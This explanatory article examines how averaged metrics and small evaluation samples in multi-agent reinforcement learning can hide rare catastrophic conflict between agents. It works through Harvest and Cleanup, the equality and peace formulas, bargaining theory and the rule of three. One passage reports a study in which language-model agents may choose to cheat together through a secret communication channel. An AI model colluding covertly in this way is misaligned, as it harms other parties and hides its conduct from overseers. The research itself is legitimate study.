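# Why average returns in multi-agent reinforcement learning can hide rare catastrophic conflict

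## What is a sequential social dilemma, and what counts as catastrophic conflict in one?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Some researchers in the field study cooperation, asking whether learners that each pursue their own reward end up sharing a resource, exhausting it or fighting over it. They often test this in sequential social dilemmas, which are games of many time steps in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all players lose if everyone does so. They then summarise the group's behaviour with averages, usually of collective return, equality, sustainability and peace. Whether these averages can reveal a rare and ruinous fight depends on what can go wrong in the games.

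### An orchard that can run out

The apple-gathering game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the basic terms. A group of players moves around a grid with patches of apples, and a player collects an apple by stepping onto it. New apples grow only near existing ones, and they grow faster when there are more apples nearby. Once the players have stripped a patch, it stays bare.

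Each player is an *agent*, a program that observes part of the grid and chooses an action at every time step, such as moving, turning or firing a beam. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent observes. Learning consists of adjusting that rule in the light of experience. The *reward* is the number that the environment returns to an agent after each step, here 1 for an apple. An *episode* is one complete run of the game, 1,000 steps in this case, after which everything resets and the bare patches are full again. An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards in one episode:

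$$R^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t$$

where $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the episode. In the orchard, the return is a count of apples. The sum of all the agents' returns is the *collective return*.

Mathematically the orchard is a *Markov game*. Such a game has a set of states (where every apple and player is), a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and on what all the players do now. The agents in Perolat and colleagues' game learn to maximise an expected value,

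$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^i_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. So the quantity that drives the learning is already a mean.

The orchard can run out because apples regrow only near other apples. In the version of the game used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an empty spot with three or more apples close by has a 5% chance of growing a new one at each step. The chance is 2% with two apples close by, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If its neighbours stay in place, a spot in a full patch waits about 20 steps for its next apple, and a spot beside a single remaining apple waits about 200. The last few apples in a patch are therefore worth far more to the group on the tree than picked, but an agent that leaves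 them there will probably lose them to another agent.

### When a game of many steps is a social dilemma

Game theorists had long studied this conflict of interests in single-move games where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear of exploitation (P > S), or both.

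No single action in the orchard counts as cooperating, though. Restraint and aggression are properties of a whole policy, and they come in degrees. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore sorted trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones by a measured behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam. They then matched the policies against each other and used the resulting payoffs as R, P, S and T. A Markov game counts as a sequential social dilemma if these four numbers satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma in a matrix game. Hughes and colleagues extended the test to any number of players by comparing what a cooperator and a defector earn as the number of other cooperators rises.

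In both versions the payoffs are expected or average returns. Two games with the same four averages get the same classification, even if P in one game comes from uniformly poor episodes and P in the other comes from mostly tolerable episodes and a few disastrous ones.

### Gathering, Commons Harvest and Cleanup

Three environments recur in this literature. In *Gathering*, which Leibo and colleagues introduced, two players collect apples that reappear after a fixed delay, so nobody can destroy the supply. Two hits from a player's beam remove the rival from the game for a set time. The hits don't change either player's reward, so the only reason to shoot is to collect apples without competition. Agents learned to shoot more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer.

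*Commons Harvest*, often called Harvest, is the orchard game described above. In the original version by Perolat and colleagues, one hit from a "time-out beam" removes the target for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty for anyone.

In *Cleanup*, from Hughes and colleagues, apples grow in a field only while the water that feeds it is clean enough. Waste keeps building up, and an agent has to leave the field to clear it, which earns no reward. The beam here works as a fine, taking 50 reward from the target and 1 from the shooter. Hughes and colleagues use the same beam in their version of Harvest.

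Later researchers have mixed these rules. The version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) combines the fine of 50 with a removal for 25 steps, while in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) a hit only moves the target to a random starting point. With the fining beam, a single hit immediately lowers the collective return by 51 apples' worth. With the time-out beam, a hit doesn't lower the return directly and can even raise it, because the removed player isn't picking apples. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the sustainable harvests that agents eventually reach in this game to agents excluding rivals rather than to restraint. A beam hit is therefore not a reliable sign of disaster, since it may be a heavy fine, a brief exclusion or a nuisance, depending on the version.

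### Too little care for the commons

The environments were built to produce collective-action failures, in which everyone contributes too little, as in Cleanup, or takes too much, as in Harvest. Perolat and colleagues watched one develop. Early in training, their agents wandered at random and ate the apples they bumped into, and the orchard stayed healthy. From about the 900th episode, the agents were so good at picking apples that they emptied the orchard about halfway through every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

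The loss in that example comes from many small acts of self-interest, without any agent having to attack another, and it returns each time the game resets. Agents built on large language models also have this problem. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier models on open-ended games related to Harvest and Cleanup and found that none fully resolved either dilemma. One agent stated that it could rely on the others' cleaning while it concentrated on harvesting.

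### When bargaining breaks down

A group can also fail because two parties want different settlements and end up with none. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) treats executed threats as a case of this. The agenda includes a small model with a Threatener and a Target. If there is no threat, both get 0. If the Threatener makes a threat and the Target gives in, the Target loses 5 and the Threatener gains 5. If the Target refuses and the Threatener carries out the threat, the Target loses 10 and the Threatener loses 2.

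The two parties' payoffs sum to zero under successful extortion, as they do under peace, because extortion only moves value from one party to the other. When the Threatener carries out the threat, the payoffs sum to −12. This outcome is inefficient in the economist's sense that both parties would have preferred another available outcome. Doing harm directly lowers the Threatener's own payoff and may also provoke retaliation.

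Why would capable agents end up in catastrophic conflict? The political scientist James Fearon asked the same question about states. Both sides lose something in a war, so there should be a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting. Suppose two agents dispute a patch worth 100 apples, agent A has a 60% chance of winning a fight, and each agent would lose 20 apples by fighting, whoever won. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 apples from the fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. Both would do better with any division that gives A between 40 and 80 apples. In general, if the prize is worth $d$, A wins with probability $p$, and each side loses $c$ by fighting, the fight is worth $pd - c$ to A and $(1-p)d - c$ to B. The range of settlements that both prefer is $2c$ wide, so it grows as fighting becomes more destructive.

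Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found three reasons why rational parties might nevertheless miss that range:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has an incentive to exaggerate. If B is stronger than A believes, A may insist on a share that B would rather fight over.
- **Commitment problems.** A deal may exist that both prefer, but one side would have reason to break it later. If B expects that A will use today's concession to take the rest tomorrow, B may fight now.
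- **Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes do not admit of division. Fearon thought this explanation less compelling than the others, because the parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots.

Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, because the parties could settle the dispute by drawing lots if they could trust the loser to accept the result. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* later added miscoordination to Fearon's list. Two agents may each commit in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible, just as two drivers in the game of Chicken may each count on the other to swerve.

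Trained policies need not reason like Fearon's states, and Clifton's agenda warns that AI systems may not be well modelled as rational agents. The explanations still show that skill alone does not remove the danger, and they suggest how the losses will be spread. A failed bargain can destroy nearly everything at stake, while a successful one destroys little or nothing. Whether a bargain succeeds may be close to chance. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If most bargains succeed, the losses will be concentrated in a few episodes.

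That pattern has exceptions. Hughes and colleagues trained Harvest agents with a reward penalty for earning less than others, and the agents kept the orchard alive by fining one another so heavily that they lost much of what they gained. Harmful conflict was routine in this case. A commons can also collapse in some episodes and survive in others.

General definitions of conflict tend to cover both kinds of failure. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word for any outcome in a mixed-motive game that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, from a depleted fishery to a war. That breadth suits a survey of risks, but measurement has to separate the two kinds, and the standard environments don't represent them equally. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021)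 point out that the usual sequential social dilemmas have one obvious form of cooperation. A bargaining problem, by contrast, has several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently. In their simplest example, the players can coordinate on payoffs of 4 and 1 or on payoffs of 2 and 2, and they get nothing if each holds out for a different option. A player could argue for the first because its total is larger, or for the second because it is equal. Agents tested only in Harvest and Cleanup may look peaceful partly because they have little to bargain about.

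### What makes an episode catastrophic

An *executed threat* is a harm that one agent threatened to inflict if another refused its demand, and then inflicted at a cost to both. *Mutual destruction* is an outcome in which conflict leaves every party far worse off than any settlement would have. A *catastrophic episode* is one that contains either of these, with harm above a threshold that the evaluators fix before the evaluation. In the orchard, they might set the threshold at the loss of half the apples that the group collects in a typical episode. The exact figure is a matter of judgement, but evaluators need to fix it in advance because, once they have seen the results, they can always set it just above the harm in the worst episode and count no episode as catastrophic.

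This definition excludes some bad episodes. If agents strip an orchard because they all pick too fast, that is a collective-action failure, however poor the harvest, because nobody fought. An isolated beam hit does not qualify either. To call it an executed threat, evaluators need evidence that it depended on the other agent's behavior, for example that the shooter holds its fire in the same situation when the other agent gives way. The definition also does not require catastrophic episodes to be rare, so their frequency has to be measured.

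When Perolat and colleagues' agents began to empty the orchard, the collective return fell steeply because every episode got worse. An average shows that kind of failure. But it can hide a rare conflict, where the agents share the apples in episode after episode until, in one of them, one side refuses the other's demand and the two ruin each other and the orchard.

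## What do collective return, equality, sustainability and peace measure?

Researchers can usually judge an agent that learns alone by its return, but total return is not enough to judge a group whose members want different things. The same total can come from an even split or from one agent taking nearly everything, and from an orchard that lasted the whole episode or one that the agents stripped halfway through. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four measures to describe a group: efficiency (another name for collective return), equality, sustainability and peace. These measures describe a group's usual behavior well, but because of how they are calculated, they are much worse at measuring what a fight destroyed.

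### The four formulas

Suppose $N$ agents play an episode of $T$ steps. As before, $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $R^i$ is its return. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expected value, which researchers estimate by averaging over episodes.

**Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

In the orchard, $U$ is the average number of apples the group collects per step. It measures how productive the group is, regardless of who gets the apples.

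**Equality** shows how evenly the agents share the proceeds:

$$E = 1 - \frac{D}{2N\,R_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $D$ is the sum of the gaps $|R^i - R^j|$ between the returns of every pair of agents, with each pair counted twice, and $R_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of all the returns. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If all agents earn the same return, the gaps are zero and $E$ is 1. If one agent earns all the return, $E$ falls to $1/N$, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve.

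**Sustainability** is the average time at which the agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right]$$

Here $t^i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward. A group that harvests steadily through 1,000 steps has an $S$ of about 500. If the agents strip the orchard early, their rewards bunch near the start, so $S$ is low.

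**Peace** is the average number of agents in play:

$$P = N - \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(o^i_t)\right]$$

Here $o^i_t$ is what agent $i$ observes at step $t$, and the function $I$ equals 1 if that agent is in a time-out after being hit and 0 otherwise. The double sum counts the agent-steps lost to time-outs, where one agent absent for one step is one agent-step. Dividing the sum by $T$ gives the average number of absent agents, which the formula subtracts from $N$. With twelve agents, $P$ is 12 if nobody is ever hit and falls as agents spend more time in time-outs.

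Each of the other three metrics can reveal something that $U$ does not measure. In one Commons Harvest experiment in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), the highest collective return of any learner was 657 apples, of which a single agent took about 560. A low equality score reveals such a monopoly. Sustainability can also vary independently of the total. In *Gossip Agents*, agents rate one another's conduct and earn extra reward for a good reputation. When they relied only on their own observations, they collected similar numbers of apples across training runs, but at very different times within the episode.

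### Naivety, tragedy and a violent recovery

Perolat and colleagues tracked all four metrics while a group of agents learned to harvest the orchard, and divided the training into three phases.

They called the opening phase *naivety*. It lasted about 900 episodes, and efficiency was close to the highest level the group would reach. Peace rose because the agents gained nothing from hitting one another with the time-out beam and soon stopped. But sustainability was already falling as the agents learned to head for the densest patches, an early sign of trouble that did not show in efficiency.

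Then came *tragedy*, the collapse in which over-skilled pickers emptied the orchard in every episode. Sustainability dropped sharply, and efficiency followed.

The recovery, which Perolat and colleagues called *maturity*, began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that when apples were scarce, they could hit a rival with the beam and take the apples the rival would have eaten. They later used the beam even when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their levels before the collapse.

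Both trends occur because enough agents are in time-out at any moment that the rest can harvest freely without exhausting the orchard. Perolat and colleagues checked this by training agents without the time-out beam. Those agents never fought, but they often ran out of apples before the episode ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower than that of agents that could shoot.

More conflict can therefore raise the collective return, but only up to a point. In a related experiment, Perolat and colleagues compared groups in which different numbers of agents used the beam. Late in training, each agent earned more by using it, whatever the others did, so every agent had an incentive to shoot. Yet the average return was highest when seven agents held their fire and the rest did not. When all of them shot, the average return was lower than this peak but still higher than when none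 did.

A higher collective return can come with either more or less fighting. In *Gossip Agents*, the groups without reputations ended up with about 50 apples per agent, while all the groups with reputations ended up with more than 110 and were also more peaceful. But among the groups with reputations, the one that shared its opinions most widely had the highest return and slightly less peace than the others.

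The history Perolat and colleagues describe is also good evidence for their metrics. They argued that nobody could have detected these changes from the agents' individual rewards, and the four curves do make them easy to follow. However, the curves captured a gradual shift in what the agents did in episode after episode.

### The same names, slightly different numbers

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, found collective return used throughout the work they surveyed on agents with mixed motives. Equality and sustainability recurred in a few studies, but the reviewers found little consensus on other ways to measure cooperation. Their list of metrics does not include peace, which Hughes and colleagues had already dropped in 2018, when they used the letter $P$ for the amount of waste that agents cleaned up.

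All four metrics are still in use. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* restate the original formulas, but other papers scale efficiency ($U$) differently. *Gossip Agents* reports it as the average return per agent, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain sum of all rewards. If ten agents collect 1,000 apples in 1,000 steps, $U$ is 1 by the original formula, 100 as an average per agent and 1,000 as a sum. Readers need to know which convention each paper uses to compare the published figures.

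Equality has variants too. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) replaces $N$ in the denominator with $N-1$, so that a complete monopoly scores 0 instead of $1/N$. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) multiplies equality by the total return and calls the product a "Sustainability Index", although it does not depend on when agents collect rewards. *OpenSocialJax* compares frontier language models by plotting average return against the Gini coefficient. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return and one of the most even distributions.

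Some researchers also use the metrics to improve agents. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model writes a program that controls every agent in the game, sees how it performed, and revises it. In Cleanup, a group can earn the same low reward because too few agents clean the river or because too many do, and these problems need opposite fixes. The other metrics help distinguish them. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality because the cleaners give up reward while others eat. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs with an average efficiency of 2.75 when it received all four metrics as feedback, compared with 1.79 when it saw only the reward.

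The four metrics together can distinguish failures that look the same on a single metric, but very different kinds of failure can still produce the same four values, as a small calculation shows.

### Two agents and one disaster

If two agents share an orchard for 1,000 steps and each collects one apple every 10 steps, each ends with 100 apples. The group's total is 200, so $U = 200/1000 = 0.2$. Their returns are identical, so $E = 1$. They collect apples at a steady rate, so $S$ is about 500. Neither agent is in time-out at any step, so $P = 2$.

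Now suppose the agents start fighting at step 500 and knock each other out for the rest of the episode. Each ends with 50 apples. Efficiency halves to 0.1, sustainability halves to about 250, and peace halves to 1. Equality stays at 1 because both agents lost the same amount.

Anyone who looked at that episode would see that something had gone badly wrong. But if it is the only one of its kind among 1,000 episodes, the averages barely move:

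| | $U$ | $E$ | $S$ (about) | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful episode | 0.2 | 1 | 500 | 2 |
| Both agents out from step 500 | 0.1 | 1 | 250 | 1 |
| Both agents out from step 950 | 0.19 | 1 | 475 | 1.9 |
| 999 peaceful episodes and one with both out from step 500 | 0.1999 | 1 | 499.75 | 1.999 |
| 999 peaceful episodes and one with both out from step 950 | 0.19999 | 1 | 499.975 | 1.9999 |

Averaging over episodes hides much of the conflict here, but the measures can also understate a conflict within a single episode, as the third row shows. If the agents destroy each other at step 950, each has already collected 95 apples, and efficiency, sustainability and peace for that episode are only 5% below their peaceful values. The agents are just as unable to continue as after the fight at step 500, but the formulas count only what they lose before the game resets at step 1,000.

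This makes the timing of a fight matter more than its severity. In a 1,000-step episode, two agents that permanently disable each other at step 950 appear to have done one-tenth as much damage as two that did so at step 500. An evaluator who wanted to know whether the agents could destroy each other would count both episodes equally.

Sustainability can even rise when agents fight. Suppose a fight at the very start keeps both agents out of the game until step 500, after which they harvest in peace. Efficiency is 0.1 and peace is 1, as in the second row of the table. But the agents now collect all their apples in the second half of the episode, so sustainability is about 750, higher than in the peaceful game. The metric measures only when agents collect their apples, not how many they collect or why they started late.

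Real results also show that sustainability does not measure how much agents collect. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* includes a simple learning program as a baseline in Gathering. The baseline collected few apples, but they were spread over the episode, so its average sustainability was 508, slightly above the 503 of the best programs that the language models wrote. Its efficiency was 0.77, against 4.59 for those programs.

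### Equality when everybody loses

Equality compares the agents' returns with one another, not with what they could have had. Two agents with 100 apples each score 1, and so do two agents with one apple each. A conflict that ruins one side and spares the other therefore lowers the score, but one that ruins both sides equally does not.

Gallego reports a case of shared failure in Cleanup from a comparison of ways to help language models write programs for a group of ten agents. One of them was GEPA, an existing method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. In one GEPA run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the objective was to raise the return of the worst-off agent. The result was a regime that Gallego describes as "everyone cleans, nobody eats". Each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 reward, so the agents earned nothing and kept losing reward. Efficiency was −2.87, a loss of about 287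 per agent over 1,000 steps, and equality was 1.00.

None of those agents attacked another, so the run is a failure of coordination and not a catastrophic conflict. But efficiency and equality would have been the same if the ten agents had each lost 287 to one another's fines. Efficiency is far below zero, which reveals the failure, but a reader who took equality as independent evidence that the group was treating its members well would be wrong.

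The metric behaves more strangely when losses are unequal. Suppose that two agents finish with returns of −10 and −50. The gap between them is 40, and the formula counts it once in each direction, which makes 80. The total return is −60, so

$$E = 1 - \frac{80}{2 \times 2 \times (-60)} = 1 + \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.33.$$

This score is higher than the 1 that the agents would have scored for perfect equality, by splitting the same loss evenly at −30 each. The score would have been 1.5 if one agent had borne the whole loss of 60. When the total return is negative, a more unequal split of the same loss gets a higher score.

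The equality formula becomes unstable when the total return is near zero. Returns of 21 and −20 give an equality of −19.5. Returns of 20 and −21, a difference of one apple for each agent, give 21.5. Neither value can be read as a share of perfect fairness, and either could dominate an average over many ordinary episodes.

This can happen in any game with fines or cleaning costs, but not in Perolat and colleagues' original orchard, where rewards are never negative. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* reports an average equality of −3.06 for the programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for Cleanup on its first attempt, with results from −15.9 to 1.00. Wei and colleagues give the range of equality as 0 to 1, but that range does not hold at the start of training in Cleanup, when they found that agents had negative returns because untrained agents kept firing the punishing beam.

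*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) applies equality to language models that can choose to cheat together. It computes the metric on scores accumulated over a whole experiment to keep the inputs non-negative. A secret communication channel lowered equality in Cleanup from 0.937 to 0.670, so the metric detected an advantage for a few agents, as intended. In a further check on individual games, the researchers excluded the few whose total score was too close to zero for a stable calculation. This is reasonable in a study of collusion, but in a study of conflict the same filter would discard any game in which everybody ended with nothing.

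*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) instead adds a small constant to the average in the denominator of the Gini coefficient to prevent division by zero. But if every agent has nothing, all the gaps between agents are zero, so the coefficient is zero and the distribution counts as perfectly equal.

The product in *Phi-Actor-Critic* avoids the reversal, perhaps by accident. Multiplying equality by the total return cancels the denominator that causes the problem and leaves the total minus a penalty for inequality. Returns of −10 and −50 then score −80, while −30 and −30 score −60, so the more even loss correctly ranks higher. Large losses shared equally also score badly, because the product includes the total. However, a reader can't tell from the product alone whether a group is poor or unequal.

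### Peace counts time, not harm

The formula for peace counts the time that agents spend in time-out, although peace sounds more like a measure of conflict than the other three metrics do. Two papers describe it more broadly than the formula. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes it as the degree to which agents' policies show defecting behaviour, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes it to the language models as the absence of aggressive beaming.

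An agent that fires constantly but always misses has no effect on peace, and neither does a successful threat. If agent B has learned what happens if it stays, agent A can drive it away from the best patch just by approaching. Nobody is hit, so peace stays at its maximum. Equality may fall because A gets more apples, but it would also fall if A were simply a faster picker.

Peace does not measure how much harm each hit does. In a 1,000-step episode, a 25-step time-out lowers peace by 0.025, whether the time-out is the only penalty, as in the original orchard, or comes with a fine of 50, as in the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The fining beam used by Hughes and colleagues causes no time-out, so agents could wipe out one another's returns while peace stayed at its maximum.

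Hughes and colleagues had a better measure of that damage. In Harvest, they plotted the number of apples the agents ate alongside the collective return. Apples and fines were the only sources of reward, so the gap between the two curves was the amount lost to fines. It showed that the agents had saved the orchard but lost an enormous amount of reward in doing so. Because the gap is an average, it does not show whether they lost that reward a little at a time or in a few ruinous exchanges.

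Peace also does not measure why an agent was hit. The shooter may have fired at random, defended a territory, punished an agent for picking the last apple, or carried out a threat after the other side refused a demand. *Gossip Agents* adds a metric called punishment accuracy, the share of hits that land on agents with a bad reputation. This helps to distinguish policing from indiscriminate attacks, but it does not show whether a hit carried out a threat.

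Because peace adds up time, many small incidents can lower the score more than one irreversible one. In the two-agent example, mutual removal at step 950 removes 100 agent-steps, the same as four ordinary time-outs of 25 steps. Suppose the two agents normally land ten hits between them in an episode, lose 250 agent-steps and continue harvesting, which gives a peace score of 1.75. In one episode, they don't fire until step 950 and then permanently remove each other. That episode scores 1.9, which is more peaceful than usual by this metric.

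## How does a rare disaster disappear between the episode and the published score?

The score that a paper reports for a group of agents is usually an average of averages. Researchers add up the rewards in each episode, average the totals over an evaluation, average those results over several training runs and, if the benchmark contains several games, average again over the games. With $M$ games (usually called tasks), $K$ training runs on each and $n$ evaluation episodes per run, the score is

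$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} R_{m,k,e}$$

where $R_{m,k,e}$ is the collective return in episode $e$ of run $k$ on task $m$, itself a sum over agents and time steps. Every one of these sums discards something that an evaluator would need in order to find a catastrophic episode.

### What each layer of averaging discards

Adding up the rewards within an episode removes the order and cause of events. Suppose peaceful episodes in the two-agent orchard return 200 apples on average, with a standard deviation of 20 because luck affects the harvest. If the agents permanently remove each other at step 950, they finish with about 190 apples. If peaceful returns follow a bell curve, nearly a third of them are lower than that, so nobody could pick out the fight from a list of returns.

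A fight in the first few steps that leaves both agents with nothing would stand out in the list of episode returns, since a return of 0 is ten standard deviations below the average. But averaging over episodes discards the individual returns. An average of 198 could come from one ruined episode among 100 or from 100 slightly poor harvests.

The next average is over training runs. Each run starts from a different random seed and produces a different policy. Suppose each of ten policies leads to disaster in one of every 1,000 episodes. If instead nine never do and the tenth does in one of every 100, the expected score is the same, but anyone who deploys the tenth policy faces ten times the risk. The error bars beside the mean seldom help, because they usually show how much the runs' averages differ. In *OpenSocialJax*, for example, the shaded bands around the learning curves are standard deviations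 across seeds.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how much an average over runs can hide. They trained language models to detect false answers, not agents to play games, but they averaged over seeds in the same way. They repeated each of 36 training set-ups 59 times and counted a run as a failure if its accuracy fell below 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. One set-up had a mean accuracy of 0.884, but almost none of its runs scored near that. Most scored about 0.97, and 12 of the 59 failed, several of them close to chance. Of the 27 set-ups whose mean was at least 0.70, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs.

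Averaging over tasks discards the scale of the harm. Different games measure returns in different units, so researchers rescale the returns before averaging them. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recommend giving the worst algorithm on each task a 0 and the best a 1. An algorithm that comes last with 180 apples then scores 0, the same as one that comes last because its agents destroyed everything.

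The score also depends on which games are played and whose returns are counted. Melting Pot is a collection of social games in which the agents under test meet unfamiliar bots. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) scores only the mean return of the tested agents, so harm to the bots lowers the score only if it also reduces the tested agents' returns. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a contest held on 51 Melting Pot scenarios. It found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that demanded no cooperation, and that some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. An entry can therefore earn a high average in games that give it little occasion for conflict.

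### What 100 episodes can show

The loss described so far would occur even with unlimited data. Real evaluations are also finite, so the sample may not include the disaster at all.

Suppose that one episode in 1,000 is a disaster that returns 0, and the rest return 200 on average with a standard deviation of 20. The true mean is

$$0.999 \times 200 + 0.001 \times 0 = 199.8,$$

only 0.2 below the mean for agents that never fight. An evaluator who runs 100 episodes has to find that difference in a sample mean with a standard error of about $20/\sqrt{100} = 2$. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the true one, and here it is ten times the size of the shift. The standard deviation does not reveal the disasters either, since they raise it only from 20 to about 21.

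The chance that 100 episodes contain no disaster is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. In the other 10% of evaluations, the mean usually falls by 2, because one missing harvest of 200 is averaged over 100 episodes. That drop is one standard error, and chance alone often produces one that large. So an evaluator who looks only at the mean will probably miss the disaster even when it is in the data.

Counting disasters works much better. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs enough episodes that the chance of seeing none is 5%:

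$$0.999^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

About 3,000 episodes are enough to detect the disasters if a person or a program checks every episode. An evaluator who looked only at the mean would need about 44,000 episodes just to make the shift of 0.2 twice the standard error, and would also need to know exactly what peaceful agents earn.

### The rule of three

An evaluator does not know the true rate in advance, and usually has the opposite question: if no disaster occurred in $n$ episodes, how common could disasters still be? If the rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the evaluator can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

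$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For large $n$ it has a simple approximation. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, a disaster that never occurs in a set of episodes could still have a rate of up to about three divided by the number of episodes. A hundred episodes without a disaster are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1%. Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials is given an upper limit of three divided by the number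 of patients, rather than a rate of zero.

The rule applies to training runs as well as episodes. If ten runs all produce peaceful policies, up to 26% of runs could still produce a violent one. Running more episodes with the same ten policies does not lower that figure, because it depends on the number of policies. Choi and colleagues use the same calculation but match the confidence level to the failure rate a user will tolerate. They need 22 runs without a failure to support a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 459 for 1%.

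They also show that a few clean runs can be misleading. The set-up that failed in 12 of 59 runs would show no failure in about a third of five-run samples. One of the rules they tested approves a set-up if its mean stays above the bar after subtracting two standard deviations. It approved 11 of the 36 set-ups based on all 59 runs but 16 based on the first five, so it became more lenient with less evidence when it should have become stricter. This happened because small samples often contained no collapsed run, which made the standard deviation small and the set-up look safe.

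### A larger penalty does not fix a small sample

One remedy is to penalize the disaster heavily. If mutual destruction returns −1,000,000 instead of 0, the true mean falls from 199.8 to about −800, which would be hard to miss.

But no evaluation of 100 episodes will produce a mean of −800. About 90% of evaluations will contain no disaster and have a mean of about 200, as before. About 9% will contain exactly one and have a mean of about −9,800. The rest will contain more than one and have an even lower mean. These means average out to −800 over many evaluations, but each evaluation either misses the penalty entirely or greatly overstates its effect.

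The usual measures of uncertainty don't reveal the missing disaster. In a sample without a disaster, the standard error is still about 2, so the evaluator would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 196 to 204 when the true mean is −800. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate such intervals, has the same problem because it draws new samples from the episodes already observed, so a disaster missing from the data is missing from every new sample.

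An evaluator who does see the disaster may be tempted to discard it as an error, because that single episode has moved the mean by 10,000. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises researchers to decide in advance what justifies excluding a run, never to exclude one because of its result, and to report how many they excluded. It also notes that crashes are often results in themselves.

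### The interquartile mean

The *interquartile mean*, a respectable statistic in reinforcement learning, discards extreme results by design. It drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the middle half.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the interquartile mean because researchers were comparing algorithms on dozens of video games with only 3 to 10 training runs per game, and rankings often depended on luck. A very high score on one game could dominate the mean. The median avoided that problem, but it could stay the same even if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games. It was also so noisy that estimating it precisely on one set of 26 Atari games took 50 to 100 runs. The interquartile mean resists outliers and gives much narrower confidence intervals from the same number of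 runs.

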